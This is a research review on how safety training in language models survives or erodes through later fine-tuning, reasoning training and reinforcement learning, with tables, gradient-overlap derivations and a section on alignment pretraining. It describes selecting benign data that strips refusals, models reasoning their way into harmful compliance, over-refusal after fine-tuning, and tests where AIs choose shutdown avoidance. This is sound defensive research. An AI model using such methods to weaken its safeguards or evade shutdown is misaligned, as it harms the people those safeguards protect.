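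Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) gave an early demonstration in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They fine-tuned two safety-trained chat models, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat, on public datasets of everyday requests with helpful answers. They then gave the models 330 harmful instructions and had GPT-4 score each response from 1 to 5. The harmfulness rate is the share of responses that scored 5.

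| Model | Fine-tuning data | Harmfulness rate before | After one pass through the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2 | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2 | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama-2 | LLaVA-Instruct (questions about images) | 0% | 18.8% |

Safety got worse in every case, but most of it remained. Even after GPT-3.5 Turbo was trained on Alpaca, its answers to two-thirds of the requests did not get the worst score. Models were consistently less safe on malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning than on other categories.

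Qi and colleagues also tried continued reinforcement by mixing safety examples into the Alpaca data. With 250, 500 and 1,000 such examples, GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate was 21.8%, 19.7% and 22.1%. All three are lower than the 31.8% without safety examples, but none is close to the original 5.5%, and quadrupling the examples did not help. The researchers suggest that training a model to imitate refusals is weaker than the human-feedback training that produced the original behavior.

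Alpaca and Dolly consist of requests that the model should fulfill, so they may teach compliance directly. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on grade-school mathematics problems, which seem more neutral, substantially weakened the safety of two small models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama 3.1 8B, though less than fine-tuning on harmful data did.

### Reasoning training

The largest losses come from training that teaches a model to write out its reasoning before it answers. In *Self-Jailbreaking*, Yong and Bach (2026) compared nine reasoning models with the models they were built from. The extra training covered harmless mathematics, science or code. On 313 harmful prompts, the attack success rate was below 5% before this training and between 60% and 95% after it. Yong and Bach counted any answer rated 2 or more out of 5 as a success, a much looser standard than Qi and colleagues used,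 so the two sets of figures aren't comparable.

The models could still recognize harmful requests. When Yong and Bach asked three of them to classify the prompts, they correctly labeled 95% to 99% as unsafe. The written reasoning often noted that a request was harmful and then gave an excuse for answering, such as a guess that the user had an innocent purpose or that the question was hypothetical. These excuses accounted for 20% to 60% of the successful attacks, depending on the model. The training data for one of the models, s1.1, contained none of the common excuse phrases.

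To check whether the excuses made a difference, Yong and Bach stopped a model right after it wrote one and regenerated that sentence until it contained no excuse. They tracked two patterns of internal activity, one associated with complying and one with perceiving harm. The excuses raised the compliance pattern and lowered the harm pattern, while the replacement sentences changed neither by much.

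Adding only 50 safety examples to the 1,000 reasoning examples behind s1.1 restored the refusals. The retrained model refused more than 95% of harmful requests and was no worse at reasoning. About 37% of its safe answers still contained an excuse for complying somewhere in the reasoning, but the model refused anyway. It recovered much better than GPT-3.5 Turbo did after training on Alpaca, possibly because these safety examples included reasoning about why to refuse.

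Some of the apparent loss of safety may come from the reasoning a model writes before it answers. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (Latif, Dailey and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3 models, whose written reasoning can be turned on or off without changing the weights. Turning it on raised the share of unsafe final answers at all four sizes tested, from 31.7% to 40.8% at one size and from 18.3% to 20.0% at the largest. These increases are far too small to explain the jump from 5% to 60%, but they mean that a before-and-after comparison can mix the effect of further training with the effect of reasoning before answering.

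### Other behaviors change in different directions

Kini and colleagues looked beyond refusals and found that the outcome depends on both the behavior and the kind of reasoning training. The table gives averages over models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters:

| Behavior | Chat models | After supervised fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning | After distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity score, neutral instructions | 18% | 42% | 31% | 20% |
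| Responses that agree with a stereotype, neutral instructions | 5% | 4% | 14% | 11% |
| Refusals of harmless ethics questions | 1% | 83% | 16% | 32% |
| Refusals of questions about events after the training data ended | 25% | 77% | 17% | 8% |

Higher is better only in the last row, where the right response is to decline. Supervised fine-tuning scores highest there only because those models refuse nearly everything, including 74% of questions about 2023 that they should have been able to answer. Privacy protection improved under distillation. When the prompt included examples of protecting personal data, the leak rate fell from 22% to 5%, compared with 83% after supervised fine-tuning.

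Kini and colleagues suggest that these changes follow from how far a model's behavior has drifted overall. They measure drift by sampling responses from the new model and averaging the logarithm of how much likelier each one is under the new model than under the old. The relationship is loose. On neutral toxicity prompts, a 1.5-billion-parameter distilled model had drifted slightly more than one trained by reinforcement learning (357 against 346), but distillation raised average toxicity by less than 3 points and reinforcement learning raised it by almost 14. Large drift is a reason to test a model again, but a developer can't tell from the amount of drift which behaviors have been lost.

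### Safety across Olmo 3's training stages

Latif and colleagues also tested the saved versions of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, which makes it possible to watch safety change from stage to stage. The figures are the shares of final answers judged unsafe on two sets of harmful prompts:

| Version | SORRY-Bench | AILuminate |
|---|---|---|
| After pretraining | 39.0% | 35.4% |
| Chat model after supervised fine-tuning | 3.0% | 4.8% |
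| Chat model after reinforcement learning | 3.9% | 9.8% |
| Thinking model after supervised fine-tuning | 8.9% | 13.8% |
| Thinking model after reinforcement learning | 7.6% | 15.3% |

Most of the gain from supervised fine-tuning lasted to the end of training. Preference tuning, the stage between the two shown, raised the unsafe rate in both models, even though the thinking model's preference data included safety examples. Including safety data in a stage evidently does not guarantee that the stage reinforces safety overall.

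These tests also offer evidence about why the larger Olmo model became safer during reinforcement learning that had no safety category. The Olmo developers released other 7-billion-parameter models that went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning on one kind of task. On SORRY-Bench, the unsafe rate fell from 39.0% to 10.3% after training on following instructions, but only to 35.1% after training on mathematics. It rose to 55.7% after training on general chat. These results favor the explanation that practice at following instructions carries over to safety, and count against the explanation that the chat grader rewarded refusals. The evidence is indirect because these models had no trained refusals to preserve, and a grader can only reward a refusal that the model sometimes produces.

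### A case in which most of the safety gain survived

In *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, Plaut (2026) expected to find the usual loss of safety training but didn't. The study used ToolEmu, a set of 144 tasks in which a model acts as an agent with simulated tools such as email or medical records. A second language model makes up the result of each action, and a third scores the agent's safety and helpfulness separately, each from 0 to 3.

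Most of the requests are legitimate but risky. For example, a user asks the agent to raise a patient's dose of the diabetes drug metformin without giving the new dose. One model guessed a dose and entered it in the record, scoring 3 for helpfulness and 1 for safety. After safety training, it asked which dose the user wanted and scored 2 for helpfulness and 3 for safety.

Plaut started with four open models of 7 to 14 billion parameters: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, Mistral NeMo 12B and Phi 4. Plaut trained them with direct preference optimization, a kind of preference tuning that penalizes the model for moving far from a reference model, usually the one it started as. To get pairs of better and worse responses, Plaut ran 27 models on all 144 tasks and had two graders score the 3,888 attempts. Half of the tasks were for training and half for testing, and the grader that scored a finished model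 was never the one whose scores were used to train it.

Some models trained for safety only, some for helpfulness only, and some for one and then the other. Plaut then defined

persistence = (safety after both − safety after helpfulness only) / (safety after safety only − safety after helpfulness only)

where "after both" means safety training followed by helpfulness training. Suppose a model scores 2.40 after safety training alone and 1.40 after helpfulness training alone, and that one trained for safety and then helpfulness scores 2.24. Persistence is (2.24 − 1.40) / (2.40 − 1.40) = 0.84. If the second stage had wiped out the first, the score would be 1.40 and persistence would be 0. If the second stage had changed nothing, persistence would be 1. Plaut defined persistence of helpfulness in the same way, for models trained in the opposite order.

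| Model | Safety persistence, weaker penalty | Safety persistence, stronger penalty | Helpfulness persistence, weaker penalty | Helpfulness persistence, stronger penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.93 | 0.89 | −0.10 | −0.21 |
| NeMo 12B | 0.79 | 0.64 | 0.24 | 0.27 |
| Phi 4 | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.40 | 0.08 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.88 | 1.05 | −0.12 | 0.01 |
| Average | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.11 | 0.04 |

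On average, 84% of the safety gain remained after helpfulness training, while safety training removed almost all of the helpfulness gain. (Values above 1 or below 0 are probably noise.)

The penalty may have contributed to the persistence of safety training, but it can hardly be the whole explanation. In the second stage, the reference model was the safety-trained one, so the penalty pulled the model back toward safe behavior. But Plaut points out that the first stage had the same kind of pull, toward the unsafe starting model, and behavior still changed a great deal. The penalty also didn't preserve helpfulness when the order of training was reversed, and the table shows that doubling it left average persistence at 0.84.

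The models' low starting scores are a bigger limitation. Before Plaut's training, the four models scored between 1.4 and 1.7 for safety with one grader and between 0.9 and 1.3 with the other. All four had already been through their developers' safety training, which seems to have done little for tasks like these. The safety that persisted therefore came from Plaut's own recent training on the same kind of task, and the experiment can't show whether the developers' earlier training would have lasted.

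The helpfulness data may also have kept rewarding safe behavior. According to Plaut, an agent that notices missing information and offers the user clear options typically scores 2 for helpfulness and 3 for safety. Plaut kept only pairs whose scores differed by at least 2, on a whole-number scale from 0 to 3. A response that scored 2 for helpfulness could therefore be preferred over one that scored 0, but it could never be the rejected response, because the other response would need a score of 4. If the second stage did reward this careful behavior, this is partly a case of continued reinforcement. Plaut similarly suggests that safety and helpfulness overlap in these tasks, but also can't rule out that the helpfulness training was ineffective.

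The study covers one benchmark, one training method and four fairly weak models. It needed roughly 400 days of computing on a single graphics processor, which helps explain why it isn't larger.

### Is safety special?

Refusals might be unusually fragile, or any skill might fade once training no longer covers it. Phan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reasoning Gains*, report that open reasoning models that handle both images and text get worse at perception and faithfulness (roughly, sticking to the material they are given) after long reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers. The usual penalty for drifting from the earlier model doesn't reliably prevent this, because it is computed only on the current task. Bringing old tasks back into training, with more weight on whichever skills were slipping, preserved the general skills and also improved reasoning.

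Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, measured forgetting question by question in nearly 30 pairs of models, because averages can hide it. Suppose a model goes from 80% to 70% on a multiple-choice test by losing 14% of the questions and gaining 4%. The average shows a 10-point drop, but the model has forgotten more than that. Some of the 14% were only lucky guesses in the first place. With four options per question, Harmon and colleagues estimate that share as

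(1 − 0.80) / 3 × (1 − 0.70) = 0.02

which leaves 12% as real forgetting.

By this measure, reasoning training that started from a pretrained model usually caused little forgetting (under 10% of questions) and large gains in mathematics and logic. Losses were moderate for general knowledge and above 20% for questions about culture. When training started from a chat model, small datasets changed little and large ones had mixed effects. A model may still be able to answer a question it now gets wrong if it is given a different prompt.

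Further training therefore weakens more than safety, but refusals seem to decline more than most knowledge. That may be because a refusal often depends on how a response begins. *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning* (Hahm, Min and colleagues, 2025) reports that every refusal Llama 3.1 8B gave to harmful web tasks began with "I cannot". A single change to that opening can affect thousands of different requests, whereas facts are more likely to be lost one at a time.

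### What separates the losses from the survivals?

The kind of behavior is one possible explanation. Hahm and colleagues also trained agents, including two of the models Plaut used, but measured whether they carried out plainly harmful requests. Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on ordinary web tasks raised its success on harmless ones from 2% to 22% and its attack success rate from 24% to 62%. Part of the rise in attack success comes from greater skill, since a model that can barely use a website can't do much harm with one. Qwen 2.5 7B shows this most clearly, because its attack success rate rose from 14% to 57% even though it refused harmful web tasks more often after fine-tuning (13%, up from 3%). But Llama's refusals fell from 32% to 8%, which is a real loss of its disposition to refuse. Later training may keep rewarding an agent for asking a question before acting, because that can be part of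 doing a job well, but refusing a job never helps to finish it.

The training method also affects how much safety remains. In *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, Cho, Song and colleagues (2025) found that the share of harmful responses rose by about 25 percentage points after supervised fine-tuning on mathematics and fell by about 3 points after reinforcement learning with checked answers. They also prove that an ideal version of this reinforcement learning leaves safety unchanged if a response's reward is unrelated to its safety. The proof concerns the best possible response distribution for each prompt, so it doesn't cover the side effects of updating weights that many prompts share.

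The average in that study also understates how much safety a model can lose, because some of its starting models had little to lose. One of them, a mathematics model, gave harmful responses to 63% of the largest set of prompts before any further training. The 32-billion-parameter chat model is a better test. Reinforcement learning raised its rate of harmful responses to the same prompts from 10% to 16%, while two models that developers made from it by supervised fine-tuning had rates of 28% and 50%.

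A likely reason is that reinforcement learning strengthens only responses the model already produces, as *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) points out, and a safety-trained model seldom produces harmful ones. Supervised fine-tuning can push it toward text it would never have written. The protection under reinforcement learning isn't dependable, though. Two of the nine models in Yong and Bach's comparison got their reasoning training only from reinforcement learning, and their attack success rates also rose to at least 60%. Cho and colleagues stopped training early and penalized drift, so longer or less restrained training may explain the difference.

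The amount of later training does not reliably predict how much safety training survives. Qi and colleagues found that more passes through the Alpaca dataset did not necessarily raise the harmfulness rate, perhaps because overfitting also made the models worse at answering harmful requests. Higher learning rates and smaller batches usually did raise it. A thousand reasoning examples were enough to severely weaken s1.1's refusals, and one of the models trained only by reinforcement learning, on 47,000 mathematics problems, ended up in the same range. The amount of training probably matters more for the gradual loss of general skills that Phan and colleagues describe.

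Plaut's and Hahm's studies differ in both behavior and method, so comparing them can't show which difference protected safety. Giving Plaut's safety-trained agents Hahm and colleagues' web training, then testing them on both careless actions and harmful requests, would separate the effects of behavior and method.

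## Is it timing or gradient overlap that decides whether safety training is lost?

A behavior may last because later updates do not push against it, regardless of when the model learned it. This would explain why Plaut's agents kept 84% of their safety gain through later helpfulness training, while training on a thousand reasoning examples severely weakened s1.1's refusals. Timing alone does not explain the difference, because in both cases the safety training came first and then stopped. On the overlap view, ending the reward for refusals does no harm by itself, and whether they survive depends on the direction in which the next stage of training moves the weights.

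### The overlap rule

Let the safety loss be a model's loss on harmful requests, with refusals as the right answers. A developer who has moved on to mathematics no longer trains on this loss, but it still has a value, and it rises if the model starts to comply. Call its gradient g_s, and call the gradient of the loss on the mathematics data g_m. One training step changes the weights by −η × g_m, where η is the learning rate. For a small step, the safety loss changes by about the dot product of its own gradient with that change (multiply the two numbers for each weight, then add up the results):

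change in safety loss ≈ −η × (g_s · g_m) = −η × |g_s| × |g_m| × cosine

Here |g| is the length of a gradient. The cosine is 1 if the two gradients point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

Suppose the learning rate is 0.01, the safety gradient has length 1, the mathematics gradient has length 2, and the cosine between them is −0.1. The safety loss changes by −0.01 × 1 × 2 × (−0.1) = +0.002 per step. If these values held for 100 steps, the loss would rise by 0.2, and a model that refused 95% of harmful requests would refuse 78%. With a cosine of +0.1, the loss would fall by 0.002 per step, so training on mathematics would make the model refuse more reliably.

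The formula has no term for when the model learned to refuse. Continued reinforcement is the case in which the current data include safety examples. For an update on those examples, the two gradients are the same, so the cosine is 1 and the loss falls by 0.01 × 1 × 1 = 0.01. In this example, one safety update undoes the damage from five mathematics updates.

Gradient overlap is hard to measure in a real model. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) compares gradients with the direction that would return a safety-trained model to its pretrained weights. Across all the weights, the cosine was only about 0.006 even where there was a significant relationship. That is still roughly 200 times the typical cosine between two random directions in a model with a billion weights, which is about 0.00003. In one component of a small Qwen model, counting only the 1,000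 weights that safety training had changed most raised the typical cosine from 0.029 to 0.119. A cosine near zero is therefore poor evidence that later training will leave refusals intact.

### Which harmless data does damage?

In *What Is in Your Safe Data?* (2024), He, Xia and Henderson gave early support to the overlap view. They searched ordinary instruction data for examples whose gradients resembled those of openly harmful examples, and found that fine-tuning on about 100 of them could make a model stop refusing harmful requests. In *Benign Samples Matter!* (2025), Guan and colleagues reported similar damage from harmless examples that were outliers within their dataset.

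Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, tested the examples that He's method had picked from the Alpaca dataset against 100 random ones. A language model scored the answers to 520 harmful requests from 1 (safe) to 5 (harmful):

| Fine-tuning data | Qwen3 1.7B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.11 |
| 100 random grade-school mathematics problems | 3.42 | 1.38 |
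| 100 random Alpaca examples | 2.92 | 1.76 |
| 100 Alpaca examples chosen by gradient | 3.68 | 3.70 |
| 100 openly harmful examples | 3.98 | 4.51 |

On the Llama model, the chosen examples raised the score four times as much as the random ones, although the selection used gradients from a different model, Llama 2. On the Qwen model, random mathematics problems did nearly as much damage as the chosen examples. When Springer and colleagues used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed, the chosen examples barely affected the Llama model (1.18).

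Similarity between safety data and later training data is not a reliable guide to whether safety is lost either. Hsiung and colleagues (2025) studied this relationship, and according to Springer and colleagues, the results show that the effect varies greatly from task to task and that natural measures of similarity predict it poorly.

*Safety Offset Learning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) examines how damage to safety training depends on the change in behavior that the data require. In its tests, ordinary harmless data did only modest damage, but harmless data that trained a model to answer where it would otherwise have refused did much more. Even then, the damage spread to harmful requests only if the model could not fit the examples with a narrow rule and instead became less inclined to refuse in general. This is probably what gradient overlap often means in practice. If the same weights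 handle sensible and excessive refusals, an update that removes the excessive ones will also weaken the sensible ones.

### Why starting at a right angle is not enough

The overlap rule fails for a model that refuses perfectly. Its safety loss is already at a minimum, so g_s is zero and the formula gives no change in that loss for any later training. The damage then depends on the curvature of the safety loss. Springer and colleagues call the few directions with high curvature alignment-sensitive, and ask whether later training moves the weights along them.

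One argument suggests that later training updates will rarely overlap much with the directions that refusals depend on. If there are 1,000 such directions in a model with 8 billion weights, a random update has only about one part in 8 million of its squared length in them. Real updates aren't random, though, and their direction changes as training goes on.

Two weights are enough to show why that matters. Suppose mathematics depends mainly on *x* and refusal on *y*, both starting at 0, and the mathematics loss near that point is

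−x − 0.1xy

At the start, changing *y* doesn't affect the mathematics loss, so the first update moves only *x*. But once *x* has grown, raising *y* also lowers the mathematics loss, so training begins to move *y* too. After time *t*, *x* is about *t* and *y* is growing at a rate of about 0.1t, so *y* has reached about 0.05t². If the safety loss is 0.4y², it has grown to about 0.001t⁴.

The table compares this with a case in which training moves *y* at a constant rate of 0.05 from the start, so the safety loss is 0.001t². The refusal rate is e^(−loss).

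| Time | Safety loss, *y* moves from the start | Refusal rate | Safety loss, *y* starts at a right angle | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 99.9% | 0.001 | 99.9% |
| 2 | 0.004 | 99.6% | 0.016 | 98% |
| 4 | 0.016 | 98% | 0.256 | 77% |
| 6 | 0.036 | 96% | 1.296 | 27% |

Doubling the time multiplies the loss by 4 in the first case and by 16 in the second. A developer who tested the second model at time 2 would see almost no damage and have little reason to expect the damage that came later.

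Springer and colleagues generalize this to any number of weights. Their result requires three conditions:

- A few directions account for nearly all of the curvature of the safety loss.
- The first update on the new task is almost at a right angle to those directions.
- The curvature of the new task's loss bends the path of training toward them, as the 0.1xy term does above.

They then derive that drift into the sensitive directions grows at least as the square of time, and the safety loss as the fourth power. They also assume that the starting model behaves exactly as its developers intended (an appendix relaxes this), that the losses are smooth, and that training follows a continuous path without noise from random batches. The result covers only the early part of training.

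The proof has a gap. It allows for an error that could grow as t³, which could be larger than the t⁴ effect when *t* is small. Part of this gap can probably be fixed. The safety loss in this setup can't be negative, so if its t² term is exactly zero, its t³ term must be zero too. The first term that can appear would then be t⁴, but this wouldn't show that the t⁴ term is as large as the theorem requires.

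The loss of safety is inevitable, as Springer and colleagues describe it, only where the third condition holds. They found that condition too computationally demanding to measure in a language model, but they did confirm the first. They also scored how far each fine-tuned model had moved along the sensitive directions. When they trained all the weights, the score was higher for data that undermined safety than for ordinary harmless data, except that it did not distinguish the Alpaca examples chosen by gradient. With LoRA, the score had no clear relationship to harm. The score uses only the final weights, so it can't show whether the drift began late or how fast it grew.

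### Random examples can break refusal too

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, argue that conflict between gradients is not the main reason fine-tuning damages safety training. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B on 100 random Alpaca examples, in some cases after extra safety training had brought the attack success rate down to 0%. Fine-tuning took only 25 updates (five passes in batches of 20), but it raised the attack success rate from 0% to 85.7% for a Llama model trained on 256 extra safety examples, and to 59.6% for one trained on 10,000. The corresponding Qwen models reached 72.4% and 67.5%.

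They then used the methods of He and Guan to rank Alpaca examples by conflict and trained on the 100 that conflicted least. The table gives attack success rates for Llama 3.1 8B afterward:

| Model before fine-tuning | 100 random examples | 100 least conflicting, He's method | 100 least conflicting, Guan's method |
|---|---|---|---|
| As released | 76.2% | 52.7% | 66.7% |
| With 256 extra safety examples | 83.0% | 54.2% | 61.8% |
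| With 10,000 extra safety examples | 63.4% | 54.6% | 70.6% |

Avoiding conflict usually helped, but every model still carried out more than half of the harmful requests. Guo and colleagues also report that high-conflict examples did comparable damage. They conclude that conflict affects how severe the loss is but isn't necessary for it.

However, a ranking is a weak way to rule out overlap, because even the least conflicting examples in Alpaca may still conflict a good deal if the whole dataset teaches compliance. The ranking also applies to the starting weights, and Springer argues that the overlap can change soon after training begins. A stronger test would use examples with a cosine of zero or more and keep checking the cosine during training.

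The training also damaged much more than the released Llama model's refusals. Its score on MMLU, a broad knowledge test on which guessing would score 25%, fell from 68.6% to 55.0% after 100 examples and to 28.0% after 5,000. Qwen gives better evidence that safety is unusually fragile, because its MMLU score dropped only from 74.3% to 69.7% after 100 examples while its attack success rate rose from 7% to 64%. With LoRA, the released Llama model's attack success rate was only 2.4% after 100 examples but reached 44.8% after 5,000.

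### The routing account

Guo and colleagues propose that safety training mostly teaches a model what to do with knowledge it already has. The model learns to represent harmful content during pretraining, and safety training then links those representations to refusal, mainly in the last layers. Harmless fine-tuning disrupts these links without erasing the representations.

After the 100 examples, the sharpest curvature of the safety loss in one part of the final layer had increased by a factor of 11.2, compared with 1.2 for a model trained on science questions. Decoding the model's internal activity at each layer, as though that layer were the last, showed that the signal for refusing still grew through the middle and late layers, but the signal for complying rose earlier and ended up stronger.

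In another test, they replaced the final layer's activity with that of the model before fine-tuning, which restored 96.9% of the original preference for refusing. This is weak evidence about where the damage occurred. The final layer's output depends on all the earlier layers, so replacing it would restore refusal almost wherever the damage was.

The recovery experiments are more convincing. Ten safety examples brought the attack success rate back to 0% after the 100-example fine-tuning, and 50 were enough after 5,000 examples. Without retraining, making the answer begin with an apology reduced the attack success rate from 85.7% to 34.9% in one Llama model and from 59.6% to 2.1% in another. An apology contains no knowledge about safety, so that knowledge must have survived the fine-tuning. Luo and colleagues' bilingual model recovered its French in a similar way.

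The routing account is compatible with the overlap view. Updates that strengthen compliance in the last layers push against refusal, and the account helps explain where this happens and why a few examples can reverse those updates. But it counts against the idea that only a small number of unusual examples cause the damage.

### Why reinforcement learning can forget less

The updates a model receives depend on the training method as well as the subject. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, science questions and tool use, using many settings for both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Among models that did equally well on the new task, reinforcement learning left earlier general skills nearly unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning reduced them, most sharply when the new task was mathematics.

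They looked for a measurement that would predict forgetting under either method. The best was the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the old and new models on the new task, which measures how much the probabilities of different answers have changed. It accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image-recognition network and 71% in the language models. In the image-recognition network, the distance the weights had moved, counting sensitive directions more heavily, accounted for only 58%. This counts somewhat against Springer and colleagues' overlap score, which is the same general kind of measurement.

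An example shows why reinforcement learning tends to change the probabilities less than fine-tuning on fixed text. Suppose a model solves a problem by method A 40% of the time and by method B 10% of the time, and is wrong the other 50%. Of all the models that always answer correctly, the closest to the original uses A 80% of the time and B 20%. Each correct answer has become twice as likely, so the KL divergence of the new model from the old is ln 2, or about 0.69. If a developer instead fine-tunes the original model on a textbook that always uses B, until the model does too, B becomes ten times as likely and the divergence is ln 10, or about 2.3.

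Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under simplifying assumptions, reinforcement learning reaches the closest fully correct solution. Geodesic's toy model gives a somewhat different result, in which the more common method gradually replaces the other. Even if A took over completely, though, the divergence would be about 0.92, far below the textbook's.

Reinforcement learning causes less forgetting because of the answers the model trains on, not because of the algorithm. In the small network, supervised fine-tuning on labels chosen to stay as close as possible to the original model caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning on answers from a model that had already gone through reinforcement learning matched that model's results. Removing the penalty for wrong answers made little difference.

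None of these tests measured refusals. Cho and colleagues' proof covers the case where reward is unrelated to safety, but they also give a bound on how much safety can change when the two are related. Their formula resembles the overlap rule but compares responses instead of gradients. Suppose half of the responses to a prompt are correct, and 80% of the correct responses and all of the wrong ones are safe. Safety starts at 90% and falls to 80% as training eliminates the wrong answers. Neither the proof nor the formula accounts for side effects on other prompts.

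### Can a developer remove the conflicting part of an update?

If the conflicting part of an update does the damage, a developer could subtract it before changing the weights. In the first example, the mathematics gradient has length 2 and a cosine of −0.1 with the safety gradient, so its component along the safety gradient is −0.2. Subtracting that component leaves a gradient of length √(4 − 0.04), or about 1.99, perpendicular to the safety gradient. Under the overlap rule, the safety loss then does not change, and the mathematics loss still falls 99% as fast as before.

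Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, apply this method, gradient projection, to the reverse problem of protecting general skills during safety training. They compute gradients on small sets of general examples, up to 200 per skill, and remove the matching parts from each safety update. They recompute the general gradients every few steps, and their results with Qwen 2.5 7B show why. The table gives accuracy on SimpleQA, a test of hard factual questions, and a score for resisting harmful requests, where higher is better:

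| How often they recomputed the general gradients | SimpleQA accuracy | Resistance to harmful requests |
|---|---|---|
| No projection | 1.57% | 63.6 |
| Only once, at the start | 1.50% | 65.1 |
| Every 10 steps | 2.91% | 65.0 |
| Every 5 steps | 3.35% | 72.6 |
| Every 2 steps | 3.49% | 80.6 |

Before safety training, the model scored 3.33% on SimpleQA. Projection preserved that accuracy only when the gradients were recent, as expected if the important directions change as the weights move. But the test offers limited evidence about general skills, because the initial SimpleQA score was so low and the MMLU score stayed between 72% and 75% under every setting.

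To protect refusals, a developer would reverse the roles and remove the part of each mathematics update that conflicts with safety. But a model that refuses almost perfectly has a safety gradient close to zero, so the developer would need to identify the sensitive directions from curvature instead. Keeping those directions up to date also requires safety examples throughout later training, as continued reinforcement does. Projection achieves less with them, because it can stop an update from weakening refusals but does not rebuild refusals that have already weakened.

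Projection can still be faster than mixing in old data. In one comparison by Sun and colleagues, projection took 2 hours 56 minutes, training on a mixture of safety and general data took 4 hours 5 minutes, and safety training alone took 1 hour 49 minutes.

### What overlap leaves to timing

The sum of the overlap at every tiny step of training equals the change in the safety loss. This is true of any smooth loss, so overlap measured along the whole path can't fail as an explanation. The overlap view makes a testable prediction only if overlap measured beforehand can predict which training will do damage.

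The gradient overlap explanation is partly right. Examples chosen by gradient did far more damage than random ones to one of Springer's two models, and avoiding gradient conflict usually reduced the damage in Guo's experiments. But the reductions were modest, and overlap measured at the start of training becomes less informative as the weights change. The time since the last safety update therefore matters even if overlap causes all of the damage.

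How a model learned to refuse also affects how much of its safety training is lost. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (Zhang, Abdullah et al., 2026) compared training on a few fixed refusal sentences with training on answers that explain why the request is harmful. On harmful requests to Llama 3 8B, the gradient in the model's output layer had a length of 58.6 for a fixed refusal and 7.3 for an explanatory answer. The fixed refusal was therefore much further from what the model would normally write. After safety training and then 10,000 harmless examples, the share of harmful answers rose from 42% to 80% with fixed refusals and from 35% to 61% with explanatory answers.

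On Qwen 2.5 7B, the shares rose from 49% to 75% and from 29% to 59%. The natural answers left the model safer at both points, but it lost slightly more of its safety between them, so their advantage on this model came from better initial training rather than better retention.

Continued reinforcement and overlap also interact. Take the first example again, with one safety update in every 100 steps. The 99 mathematics updates do damage in proportion to the length of the safety gradient, while the safety update does good in proportion to its square. The two balance when

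|g_s| = 99 × 2 × 0.1 = 19.8

The safety gradient generally grows as refusals weaken, so a balance at 19.8 probably means the model has lost most of its refusals. With a cosine of −0.006 instead of −0.1, the balance comes at about 1.2, and the same small amount of safety training could keep refusals close to their original strength. If the cosine were zero or positive throughout, the model would need no safety examples.

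Developers rarely know the cosine in advance, and it can change during training, so there is a practical reason to keep some safety examples in the data, though they don't have to be the original ones. In *GR-SAP*, Fang, Zhou and Chen (2026) had models generate substitute safety data and mixed it into later fine-tuning. This substantially reduced the loss of safety while keeping performance on the new tasks about the same.

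## Does shaping done before reinforcement learning last through it?

Several groups have tried to shape a model's behavior early instead of supplying safety examples at every later stage of training. In this approach, called alignment midtraining, they train the model on documents about how AI systems behave before it learns to chat or goes through reinforcement learning, hoping that later training will build on the tendencies it picks up. If those tendencies last without further reinforcement, one-time shaping is sturdier than the claim about reinforcement suggests. Three experiments from 2026 come closest to a direct test, and their main results disagree.

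### Documents about good and bad AI behavior

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained four 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch, each on about 550 billion tokens of text. They trained one on ordinary web text, another on web text with most discussion of AI removed, and the other two on ordinary text plus synthetic documents, such as news articles and movie plots, in which an AI faces a high-stakes choice. The AI chooses well in one model's documents and badly in the other's. These documents made up about 1% of the training text.

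The test had 4,174 questions, each offering a well-behaved option and a tempting bad one, such as avoiding shutdown or gaining resources. The synthetic documents described situations like those in 2,671 of the questions. The remaining questions came from textbooks on AI safety, and no documents matched them. Before post-training, the models chose the bad option this often:

| Pretraining text | Questions that the documents covered | Textbook questions |
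|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% |

All four models then went through the same supervised fine-tuning and preference tuning. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model chose the bad option on the covered questions 34% of the time, and the model trained on the well-behaved documents chose it 9% of the time. The gap narrowed from 36 points to 25, though the added instruction may account for some of the change.

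The shaping was not quite one-time, because about 150,000 of the 2.15 million fine-tuning conversations and 26,000 of the 270,000 preference pairs concerned safety. But those examples dealt mainly with misuse and toxic content, while the documents dealt with deception and the pursuit of power. Tice and colleagues attribute a slight rise in bad choices after post-training, in the model that had started out best, to this mismatch. It is harder to explain why the model trained on documents about badly behaved AIs made fewer bad choices after post-training than the ordinary model did, since this means it did not simply keep the behavior in the documents.

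The experiment had one training run per condition, and it included no reinforcement learning.

### Reasoning training with no safety data

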